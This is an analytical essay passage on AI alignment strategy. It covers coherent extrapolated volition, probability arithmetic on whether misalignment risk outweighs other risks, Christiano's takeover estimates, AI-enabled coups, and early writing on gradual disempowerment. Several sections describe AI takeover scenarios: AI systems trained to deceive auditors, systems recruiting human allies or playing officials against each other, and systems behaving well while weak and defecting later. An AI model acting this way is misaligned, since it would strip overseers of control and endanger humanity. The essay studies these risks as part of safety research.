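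This is a good answer to some questions. Yudkowsky imagined that humanity would choose a small set of basic rules and leave people to run their own lives. An AI might find that nearly everyone would want protection from murder and disease, and let each country make its own law on assisted dying. This is close to Gabriel's first approach, which looks for principles that people already share. But Gabriel wants real people to endorse the principles, while CEV relies on the agreement of improved versions of those people. An AI following CEV can therefore overrule a real person who rejects the result, because an improved version of her would agree to it.

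An AI cannot stay neutral on other questions, such as assisted dying. Some people oppose it because they fear that relatives will pressure the sick, and better evidence might change their minds. Others believe that nobody should ever end a human life, and might still believe it after learning every relevant fact. Requiring less agreement to prevent something does not resolve this, because one side wants to prevent a killing and the other wants to prevent the state from forcing a patient to go on suffering.

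CEV also escapes Arrow's theorem, which is about rankings, by taking account of how strongly people feel, but it then faces the equally difficult problem of comparing the strength of different people's feelings. An AI that could model minds in detail would have far more information than a reward model trained on comparisons, and people could not fool it by exaggerating. But it would still need a common scale for measuring those feelings, and Yudkowsky does not provide one.

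The programmers would have to make other choices, such as how far to extrapolate people's wishes and whether to start with all living humans or also include other animals. Different starting points might lead to different futures that each seemed right by its own standards. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He was content with any of these futures as long as it was a good place to live. People who expect to do badly in some of them have more reason to care which one the programmers pick.

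### Out of reach on the first try

By 2022, Yudkowsky no longer thought that anyone could build an AI that follows coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in time. In item 24 of the list on MIRI's website, he writes that the data, the learning method and what the AI would have to learn are all out of reach for a first try. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* similarly reserves CEV for developers who are "extremely confident" that they can give an AI complicated goals.

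Item 24 supports Gabriel's case against the simple thesis. If an AI that follows humanity's considered wishes is much harder to build than one that carries out a limited task, then the choice of goal affects the technical problem. Developers who can build only the limited kind cannot implement some answers to the normative question.

In the same list, Yudkowsky writes that trolley problems, such as whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five, are "not an interesting subproblem". He expressed a similar view in 2004, when he compared arguing about an AI's values to planning a victory party before the battle. He also announced that members of his mailing list would have to donate to his institute before speculating about what CEV would do, with $10 buying 48 hours.

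But he also wrote in 2004 that a project can fail as easily on the last step as on the first, and that most successful revolutions had failed at the last step, which was to be nice.

It is reasonable to dismiss trolley problems, since an AI could do a great deal of good without solving them, but less reasonable to dismiss the question of who decides. The other route in item 24, corrigible AI, leads to a system that takes on whatever values its operators give it. If the operators disagree with each other, or with everyone else, they need a fair way to decide, and CEV is not available to provide one.

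Yudkowsky's defenders could answer that a corrigible AI might carry out a pivotal act, and that humanity could then take centuries to settle its disagreements. This would make the choice of values much less urgent, provided the operators gave up their power afterwards. But the operators would still have to make some contested choices straight away, such as which projects to stop and how much force to use.

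Choosing whose values an AI should follow is more dangerous if a superintelligence makes the result permanent, because a majority's mistake could then never be undone. Arrow's theorem alone does not make the choice a hard problem, since every democracy lives with an imperfect voting rule and people who lose one election can win the next. Yudkowsky's example of the selfish 80 per cent shows that a majority could make a permanent mistake even if the AI worked perfectly and consulted everyone. The obvious remedy is a list of guaranteed rights, but somebody would have to write it, and people disagree about what it should contain.

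## Whether near-certain misalignment makes the other problems unimportant

The pessimists' answers to the four problems share an assumption, which is that misaligned AI will probably kill everyone before anything else can go permanently wrong. Spelled out, this becomes the alignment-first argument:

1. Misaligned AI will almost certainly kill everyone.
2. The other problems matter only if it doesn't.
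3. If people succeed at alignment, aligned AI can solve the other problems for them.
4. The other problems therefore deserve little attention now.

MIRI defends a version of the claim about extinction in *The Problem*. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, MIRI's chief executive also came close to claiming that aligned AI would solve the other problems. The argument was that intelligence and new technology have produced almost all the greatest improvements in human welfare, so a superintelligence that people could steer would help with many other things they want.

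### What the arithmetic shows

Let *p* be the probability that misaligned AI ruins the future, and let *q* be the probability that one of the other problems ruins it if misaligned AI does not. The other problems then ruin the future with probability (1 − *p*)*q*, and the chance of a good future is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 0.4.

| *p* | Other problems ruin the future | Good future |
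|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The other problems are eighty times more likely to ruin the future when *p* is 0.2 than when it is 0.99. They are ten times more likely to do so at 0.9 than at 0.99, and MIRI's "upward of 90%" covers both values. At 0.9, they have a 1 in 25 chance of ruining the future, which is an enormous risk by ordinary standards.

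Someone who says that Yudkowsky underweights these problems could therefore mean either that he gives them less weight than his own *p* implies, which would be inconsistent, or that his *p* is too high, in which case his priorities make sense given what he believes and his mistake is about alignment. Someone who was nearly certain of extinction in 2022 had a reason to write a list that hardly mentions anything else, so the charge of inconsistency looks weak on these figures alone. His *p* may well be too high, but critics cannot prove that by showing how bad a coup or a war between AI systems would be.

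The alignment-first argument also leaves out how hard each risk is to reduce. At *p* = 0.99, solving all the other problems completely would raise the chance of a good future from 0.6 to 1 per cent. Lowering *p* from 99 to about 98.3 per cent would do as much. Putting alignment first makes sense if lowering *p* by two thirds of a percentage point is easier than solving everything else. MIRI presumably thinks it is, since it hopes a worldwide halt would lower *p* by far more. But a pessimist who thought nothing could lower *p* would have no reason to prefer work on alignment to work on anything else.

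### Christiano's estimates in 2023 and 2026

In estimates published in 2023, Christiano gave the other problems about as much weight as an AI takeover. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* breaks these estimates down. He estimated a 46 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| How the future is ruined | Estimate |
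|---|---|
| AI systems built by people take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter ones they build do | 7% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Anything else | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

In these terms, *p* is 0.22. The other causes contribute 0.24, slightly more than takeover, so *q* is about 0.31 (0.24 ÷ 0.78). These causes only roughly match the four problems, because they include wars between people as well as wars between AI systems.

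Christiano warned readers not to rely on the numbers. He said they had about half a significant figure, and that he might give 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent another. Only the 15 per cent for takeover by systems that people build was closely related to his job, and he advised even more strongly against deferring to him on the rest. The estimates are therefore poor evidence about how likely a war or a permanent dictatorship is. They do show that someone who worked full-time on misalignment, and took it very seriously, could still think that most of the danger came from other problems.

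By November 2026 Christiano was much more worried about the near future. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and he opened that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

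A few days later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that the risk of a takeover in the next year is more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers go at full speed without precautions that would slow them down. He sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports an estimate of nearly 50 per cent for a takeover within three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps.

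That figure can't be compared directly with the 22 per cent from 2023, which was an estimate for a world where people make realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. When a reader asked him in 2023 about a world without such efforts, he also said about 50 per cent. The clearest change is in the timing, because he once put the danger at some unknown date and now puts it within three years. He may also have become more pessimistic about the odds, since companies that aren't proactive might still make some effort.

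If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is still 0.31, the other problems would contribute about 0.15 instead of 0.24. That is about a third less, so they would still matter considerably. Even a researcher who thinks an AI takeover could be imminent would need a *p* much closer to 1 for the alignment-first argument to work.

His definition of takeover also includes outcomes short of extinction. In 2023 he expected most people to die in only about half of takeovers. Some of the remaining cases would meet Yudkowsky's bar for success.

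### How the other problems raise the risk of misalignment

The arithmetic so far treats *p* as fixed regardless of how people behave towards each other, but rivalry between them may be one of the main reasons an AI ends up misaligned.

Ryan Greenblatt gave an example in his debate with the defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Company A doesn't care whether humans stay in control of its AI, and company B does. Either may be up to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely, and the first to finish takes everything. B spends a month on alignment, which has a 50 per cent chance of success. A third of the time, B starts more than a month ahead and still finishes first. Humans therefore keep control in one case out of six. Without company A, the same month of work would have given them a 50 per cent chance, and B could have taken longer.

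Greenblatt argued that this failure is ordinary misalignment, not a gradual loss of influence. The example also shows that competition can raise *p* from 50 to 83 per cent without changing the technical problem.

Yudkowsky would say that a month of work achieves almost nothing, so *p* would be close to 1 with or without company A. But rivalry then matters more over longer periods. MIRI says that alignment could easily take several generations of researchers, and that the world seems extremely unlikely to have that long. One reason is that a cautious project that stops cannot make a careless one stop too. The pessimists' estimate of *p* therefore already includes a judgement that companies and countries will not hold back.

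Weak security makes it even harder for companies to hold back. Christiano told Patel that if a company built a very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety reasons, there would be a good chance that someone would steal it or the methods for building it. A company that saw its AI going wrong might then be unable to slow down, because China could have the same system. He wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

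An attempted coup would raise *p* more directly. In a discussion of AI-enabled coups under Forethought's report, one participant pointed out that a plotter has to trust AI with power and can't easily have people supervise it, since most people would oppose the plot. Another thought that the plotter's preparations would massively increase the risk of an AI takeover. If Nathan Reeves, the fictional official in Forethought's story, had unknowingly relied on a misaligned AI, that AI would already have been trained to deceive auditors and deployed in the army, and Reeves would have wanted to keep everyone else from examining it closely.

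The same participant argued that the mere possibility of a human takeover makes racing more tempting, because winning might give someone personal control over everyone and losing might leave them under someone else's. A misaligned AI could also offer ambitious people more power in return for more influence, as the participant believed the conquistadors had done in the Americas.

Christiano described a similar strategy in one of his Toronto lectures. He said that an AI system working against a company or a government could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals" (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If the government then took dramatic action to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was out of control or officials were abusing their power. This confusion would be easier to create in a country where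 citizens already had good reason to fear a coup.

None of these mechanisms has been measured, but they weaken the alignment-first argument, which counts only the direct damage from the other problems. At *p* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.4, that damage lowers the chance of a good future by 0.4 percentage points. If a struggle for power raised *p* from 98 to 99 per cent, the chance of a good future would fall from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent, a larger loss of 0.6 points.

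### Whether a coup could be the lesser evil

A coup could also happen before alignment succeeds or fails. It would require AI that can replace soldiers and officials, which developers may build before superintelligence. If there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody seizes permanent power before superintelligence arrives, that chance does not shrink as *p* rises. This looks like a serious problem for the claim that other dangers matter only if misaligned AI spares us.

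A pessimist can answer that preventing the coup would achieve very little. At *p* = 0.99, the people saved from a dictator would still have only a 0.6 per cent chance of a good future. Preventing the coup would therefore add 0.05 × 0.006, or 0.0003, to the total chance of a good future.

One commenter on Forethought's report took this reasoning further. If a human takeover is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and prevents one by ending the race, it "might be the best thing that could happen to humanity". Another participant calculated that if a human dictator would reduce the future's value by 10 per cent and misaligned AI would eliminate it, the dictator is the better choice whenever the chance of an AI takeover exceeds 10 per cent. At *p* = 0.99, the alignment-first argument would therefore seem to imply that a coup is the better choice.

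This conclusion depends on the coup preventing an AI takeover, and the plotter's likely actions give good reason to doubt that it would. The international race might also continue after one country had fallen. One participant initially agreed that the remaining risk would be much lower, but for a different reason, that the AI had evidently followed orders and handed power back to its user. If so, alignment had been going well, and the coup had mostly replaced futures in which nobody would have taken over.

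Someone else in the discussion doubted that a successful coup would be such reassuring evidence. A misaligned AI might keep a human ruler in place as long as he was useful, and the ruler would believe he was in charge. A coup would also mean that people had neglected precautions against misaligned AI, such as audits and secure computers. The coup is bad on either view, because it destroys a good future or leaves much of the original danger in place.

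### Whose problems an aligned AI would solve

Whether aligned AI can solve the other problems depends on whom it is aligned to. An AI that followed humanity's considered wishes might solve all four, but Yudkowsky thinks we can't build one on the first try. A corrigible AI would work on whatever problems its operators gave it.

Such an AI is most likely to help with a gradual loss of influence, because people would have years to ask for advice and act on it. It might be less useful in a conflict between two groups that each had a loyal AI, and it might make things worse if its own operator tried to seize power. If Reeves asked his perfectly obedient AI to deal with the threat of a coup, it would presumably protect him from his rivals.

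People have to choose values before an AI can help them with that choice. Suppose a government asks an aligned AI to design a fair way for citizens to decide what AI should do. Somebody has already decided that the government may ask and who counts as a citizen. The AI could suggest changes to both decisions that would improve them, but the people with access to it would choose whether to accept them.

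A more modest argument for working on alignment first is that its deadline is closer. This argument avoids some of these difficulties and doesn't require *p* to be near 1. If Christiano is right that a takeover could happen within three years, it makes sense to leave a problem that unfolds over decades until later, as Davidson recommends for most work on gradual disempowerment. But this is no reason to postpone work on coups, because the dangerous moment for a coup may come at the same time as the one for alignment, or sooner.

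### When the remedies agree and when they conflict

The need to choose between these dangers depends on the remedy. A defender of Forethought's report pointed out that several safeguards against a coup, such as alignment audits and clear rules for military AI, also reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Security against tampering, for example, makes it harder for a misaligned AI to pass its goals on to its successors. People who disagree about *p* can support all of these safeguards.

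They will disagree about merging the leading AI projects into one. The same defender guessed that a merger would make a human takeover more likely and misalignment less likely. Suppose it lowers *p* by two percentage points but raises *q* from 0.4 to 0.7.

| Starting value of *p* | Chance of a good future with separate projects | Chance after a merger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.6% | 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.9% |
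| 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% | 0.82 × 0.3 = 25% |

The pessimist and the optimist agree about everything the merger would do, but it improves the odds by half under the pessimist's estimate of *p* and cuts them nearly in half under the optimist's. In cases like this, the choice of policy depends on the estimate of *p*, and a mistake in either direction could do great harm.

### The argument that talk of control feeds the race

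The pessimists' best reply is that discussing these problems can do harm. Politicians and the public have limited attention for AI, and debating who should control superintelligence leads them to believe that somebody could. If a government believes that whoever builds superintelligence first will rule the world, every warning about a rival's intentions becomes a reason to build it before the rival does.

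In *The Problem*, MIRI tries to remove this motive by arguing that the winner would not control what it had built. MIRI compares superintelligence to a "global suicide bomb" that goes off at an unpredictable time, and says that if you build one, "the ASI has you". On this argument, it would not help for the "right" people to build it before the "wrong" ones, and humanity has to stop treating AI as a matter of international rivalry.

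People who worry about coups accept part of this. A commenter on Forethought's report suggested that leaders who believed in the danger might put their own allies in charge of AI companies or speed up the race with China. Another replied that this amounts to "doing a coup before someone else does". The first commenter noted that the United States and the Soviet Union kept supporting dictators whose loyalty was very doubtful during the Cold War, which shows that fear of a rival's power can make leaders reckless.

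MIRI's remedy for that fear works only on people who accept its estimate of *p*. A president who thinks the chance of extinction is 20 per cent may still prefer that risk to certain rule by an enemy. If nobody discusses how to share or limit the power AI brings, the president will still be afraid and still have a reason to race. An agreement that no country or person will use AI to dominate the others could do more to slow this president than another argument about extinction.

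Attention may also be less fixed than the reply implies. Nielsen thinks many people have dismissed existential risk from AI altogether because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. Other dangers might persuade them. One commenter on Forethought's report thought the public might find a coup easier to grasp than misalignment as a reason to pause AI. MIRI itself looks for allies in a similar way. It wants governments to build an "off switch", the systems needed to shut down or ban advanced AI projects. It hopes that people who do not support a full ban will support the switch because it could also stop smaller accidents, such as a wave of automated misinformation during a health emergency.

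MIRI's recent policy work now names dangers besides misalignment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its research agenda, lists misuse by rogue actors, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in alongside the failure to control AI. When a reader on LessWrong complained that the agenda mixed up catastrophes with the end of civilisation, someone conceded the point in a reply and suggested that people who care most about the long-term future should rank loss of control as the worst danger, perhaps followed by a bad lock-in, and then by misuse and war.

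The agenda's preferred plan is to build the off switch and then halt development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that governments could enforce a halt by monitoring advanced chips, restricting the publication of better algorithms and steering key researchers towards safer work. The same monitoring would help against misuse. The *Summary* adds that the switch would lower the risk of war and help prevent authoritarian lock-in, but only if countries built it together. A government that built it alone could shut down everyone else's AI and keep its own. Other countries would have good reason to resist such a plan, so even someone who is 99 per cent sure that misaligned AI will kill everyone has to work out who would control the switch.

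## Who stated these problems first

The no-peer claim is about people who notice dangers without being told, so it matters who first described the four problems and how close those people were to the pessimist circle. Someone can discover a problem, import it from another discipline by noticing that it applies to AI, or develop one that others have already described.

At least two of the problems are as old as the field of AI alignment. In April 2000, Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* magazine about the dangers of new technology. He quoted a passage about two possible futures from the 1995 manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber. In one, people depend on machines so heavily that they can no longer switch them off. In the other, a tiny elite controls the machines and no longer needs anybody else's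 work. Joy himself warned that small groups would gain the power to destroy on a scale that had once required a state.

### Alexander's argument about competition

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a much fuller case for a gradual loss of human influence in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). The essay uses Moloch, the name of an ancient god of child sacrifice, for situations in which competition makes everyone give up something they value and leaves nobody better off. In one example, rats reach an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until food runs short, and a sect that gives up art to look for food survives slightly better than the others. After enough generations, none of the rats make art, and they are still short of food.

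Alexander thought four things had kept human societies from ending up like this: spare resources, physical limits, people's ability to coordinate, and the need for companies and politicians to please people. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to pay enough to attract workers and grow coffee that Americans will buy. If a robot picks coffee more cheaply, the plantation's owner no longer has a reason to care what the workers want. Once robots can do everything better than any human, most people will have nothing to offer as workers and little money to spend as customers.

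Alexander made similar arguments about elections, which reward whatever wins votes, and about ideas, which can spread without being true or useful. Kulveit and his co-authors examined these two systems and the economy in *Gradual Disempowerment* in 2025, and they also used coffee as an example. Alexander also anticipated Davidson's main objection by allowing that a few people who owned the robots might do well.

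Much of this came from older work. Alexander used the prisoner's dilemma and Malthus's theory of population, and remarked that Marx seemed to have understood the point about capitalism very well. For the future of AI he relied on Bostrom and on Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson had described a world of emulated human minds that run on computers and compete by copying and editing themselves. Alexander feared that they would edit out everything that didn't help them compete. Hanson was one of Yudkowsky's best-known opponents, and MIRI published their long dispute about how AI would develop as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

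But Alexander's solution was close to Yudkowsky's. He wanted a superintelligence with human values to act as a "Gardener" and permanently suppress the competition. He thought an AI that improved itself quickly could get far enough ahead to do this, and that people would be "super-doomed" if several AIs did so at once. His essay therefore contains both the problem and a version of the alignment-first argument. This may help explain why someone in the pessimist circle could know the problem well and still not give it an item of its own.

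### Christiano's slow catastrophe

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes a world with no single dominant AI. In the first half, he argues that machine learning will make people much better at reaching goals they can measure, but not goals they can't. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was good.

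Substitutes for what people want would then increasingly steer society. Police forces would reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Investors would own shares in very profitable companies, but their advisers would deceive them about what their money was achieving. People would correct such problems at first, but the corrections would eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, and people would leave them to the same kind of trial and error. Many people would be getting richer, so people might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

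Christiano added a mechanism specific to machine learning, and his example of investors is an early reply to the argument that owning the AI would keep people in control. But he presents all this as what happens "if we fail to solve intent alignment", that is, fail to get an AI to try to do what its operators want, so his story doesn't show that people could lose influence to obedient AI. In the second half of *What failure looks like*, which is closer still to Yudkowsky's concerns, some AI systems seek influence, behave well while they are weak, and stop cooperating once people can no longer recover from a widespread failure.

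Christiano wrote that none of these concerns were novel. A later reviewer traced the first half to Christiano's 2013 essay "Why Might the Future Be Good?", which gave a more hopeful answer to a similar question about an economy transformed by AI.

### Critch's production web

In March 2021, Andrew Critch argued in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) that something similar could happen even if no single AI was to blame. The essay describes processes that continue no matter who carries out each step. Critch compares them to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is at the front.

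In his main story, companies buy software that does their managers' jobs, and firms that refuse to use it fall behind. The automated firms begin to trade mostly with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. They also sell people cheap goods, so regulators struggle to show that anyone has been harmed. By the time people understand what is happening, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms eventually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

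Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate and keep up with the firms. Every version ends the same way because competition pushes it there. He concludes that correcting or shutting down one AI or company would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

Of the early texts, this is the closest to *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the 2021 comments contain much of the later debate. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher partly supported by MIRI, thought the companies' AI systems were simply misaligned with their owners. If each AI served its own user, she thought, people could probably ask those systems to design more cooperative ones, though she wanted more research on this.

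Christiano agreed that the story seemed to depend on misalignment. He asked why an AI chief executive loyal to its shareholders would stop paying them, or fail to warn the board about where things were heading. Critch answered that the board would have told the AI to stop checking in, because the meetings slowed the company down. Every board would want the others to slow down too, but they would fail to agree, partly because of antitrust law.

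Critch also objected to treating alignment as something an AI either has or lacks. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero (about 4 × 10^−44), whereas 1 stays 1. Small departures from what people want could compound similarly over a long chain of decisions. The comparison assumes that errors accumulate and nobody corrects them, and much of his disagreement with Christiano was about that assumption.

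Christiano thought that preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, even over cosmological periods. Critch agreed about the long run, but thought that ignoring those values could be a large advantage early on, when that advantage would decide who survived. Four years later, Greenblatt and the defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* disagreed about almost the same thing, and one sceptical reader of that paper referred back to Kosoy's and Christiano's comments.

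### Soares's response to Critch

Soares (2022) discussed Critch's approach in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, five weeks after Yudkowsky posted the list. Soares invents an "imaginary Andrew Critch" who wants AI teams to agree not to race or cut corners, and replies that "that ship sailed in, like, late 2015". He says he would welcome such an alliance, but its members would still have to stop everyone outside it from ending the world, and its leaders would need to tell good plans from bad ones.

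The imaginary Critch then suggests that governments regulate AI worldwide. Soares says that good enough coordination would be a way to win, but that the world is nowhere near it. He advises people who disagree to practise on an easier problem, such as getting countries to prepare together for the next pandemic.

Soares warns that the people he portrays would probably not endorse his descriptions, and that warning matters here. He judges cooperation by whether it would give researchers time to solve alignment, and he does not address Critch's argument that competition could itself destroy humanity in his reply. He treats Critch as offering a poor solution to Yudkowsky's problem, when Critch had also described a different problem.

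### Problems with many AI systems

Bostrom, then at Oxford, devoted a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to "multipolar" scenarios, in which no single AI or group dominates. He compared workers to horses, whose numbers collapsed when cars and tractors replaced them. He already made Davidson's point that cheap copying could push digital workers' wages down to their running costs, and he thought people who owned capital could still become rich. He asked whether such a world might later unite under a single power, perhaps by treaty. He applied economics and evolutionary theory to AI, but did not set out a programme for building AI systems that cooperate.

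Critch and David Krueger gave that work a framework in *ARCHES* in 2020. They sorted research by how many people and how many AI systems were involved, from one person instructing one AI to many people relying on many systems. This made it easier to see how much alignment research dealt only with the simplest case. They also described how unemployment caused by automation could lead, step by step, to extinction.

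Later that year, Allan Dafoe, who directed a centre for AI governance at Oxford, published "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" with DeepMind researchers. The paper turned a general worry into questions for machine learning, such as how AI systems could understand each other and make credible commitments. Critch noted that Dafoe's co-authors had strong backgrounds in training several AI systems together, and that one of the most prominent, Joel Leibo, was not on DeepMind's safety team. Critch complained that hardly any technical researchers of existential risk studied such group processes, although many other AI researchers did.

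Critch's 2021 essay adds an example of a conflict that nobody wants. Two countries build AI systems to detect attacks and promise to answer any attack by annihilating the enemy. One system malfunctions, either retaliating by itself or reporting a false attack to officials who have orders to retaliate, and the resulting war kills everyone. Better detectors would make this accident less likely, but Critch also blames the practice of deterring threats with threats. That practice is familiar from the Cold War, and AI mainly makes it faster.

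MIRI researchers were studying one part of the subject, cooperation between programs that read each other's code, six years before Critch and Krueger's report.

### Power and the choice of values

The idea that rulers depend on their supporters comes from political science. Alexander suggested that an absolute monarch faces no competition, and a reader objected that a monarch has to keep generals and officials on his side. The reader cited *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), in which the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that every ruler must satisfy some group of people, and that dictators differ mainly in having a smaller group to satisfy. Davidson and his co-authors added that AI could shrink that group to almost no one.

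Researchers at Oxford were also treating superintelligence as a political problem well before the list. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn asked what would make the politics of superintelligence unusual and which considerations should therefore count for more in long-term policy. They wrote the first version in 2016.

The mathematics of combining people's preferences goes back to Condorcet in the eighteenth century, but Yudkowsky was among the first to ask whose preferences a superintelligence should follow. In 2004, he assumed that the programmers of the first one would have "no special moral privileges". He proposed coherent extrapolated volition partly to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's design.

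Yudkowsky also made an early version of the no-peer claim. He wrote that only his own institute had even tried to deal with the possibility that programmers might give an AI the wrong moral principles and humanity might regret it forever. He had not seen another proposal that took this possibility into account, "not even a casual guess".

His standard for success was higher then. He wrote that other people's plans "would fail even if they succeeded", because an AI could follow its instructions perfectly and still ruin the future. His example was *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story in which robots protect people from all harm and take away their freedom. He wrote that in such a case "the future of humankind is lost", but under his 2022 standard the robots' makers would have solved alignment. He already thought this outcome unlikely, because people careless enough to choose such foolish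 goals would probably also get the engineering wrong and kill everyone.

Outsiders were raising the politics of AI design at about the same time. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, read Yudkowsky's section on avoiding a fight as advice to ignore politics. He had made the same complaint about SIAI's earlier guidelines. He found the section confusing, so he may have misread it, but he clearly thought that who designed the AI was an important question in its own right.

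### Discovery, import and development

None of the main texts is a pure discovery, and several of their authors had some connection with Yudkowsky or MIRI.

| Author | Connection with the pessimist circle | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Debated Yudkowsky at length | Imported economic competition into forecasts about digital minds |
| Alexander | Shared Yudkowsky's hope for one aligned superintelligence | Imported coordination failures from game theory and economics |
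| Bostrom | Had written about AI ethics with Yudkowsky | Developed the economics of a world with many AI systems |
| Christiano | Wrote a paper with Yudkowsky and others, and often debated him | Developed a slow failure driven by machine learning |
| Critch | Former research fellow at MIRI | Developed a version in which no single AI is to blame |
| Dafoe and colleagues | Worked at Oxford and DeepMind | Imported research on groups of learning agents |

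The authors claimed little originality. Alexander said that his complaint about capitalism was hardly new, and Christiano said the same of his whole essay. When Kosoy questioned the need for a new kind of research, Critch, who thought the work was neglected rather than new, apologised for seeming "more revolutionary than intended".

Importing a problem from another field deserves some credit, since somebody has to notice that it applies. Yudkowsky also borrows from other fields, taking his main evidence about training from human evolution and his model of a good researcher from computer security. Developing a problem can also change what people should do about it. Solving intent alignment would prevent the catastrophe Christiano described in 2019, but if Critch is right, it would not be enough to prevent the one Critch describes.

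The personal connections are harder to judge. Critch's biography says he also co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation with close ties to MIRI, so he certainly knew the pessimists' arguments, and they probably influenced his belief that AI could end humanity. They are much less likely to have pointed him to the production web, since Kosoy took it for ordinary misalignment and Soares saw Critch's work as a way around the real problem. The earlier work Critch cites includes Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, on how societies get stuck in bad arrangements, as well as sociology, a proposal to use market-like competition to find ways of regulating AI, and Charles Perrow's 1984 study of industrial accidents.
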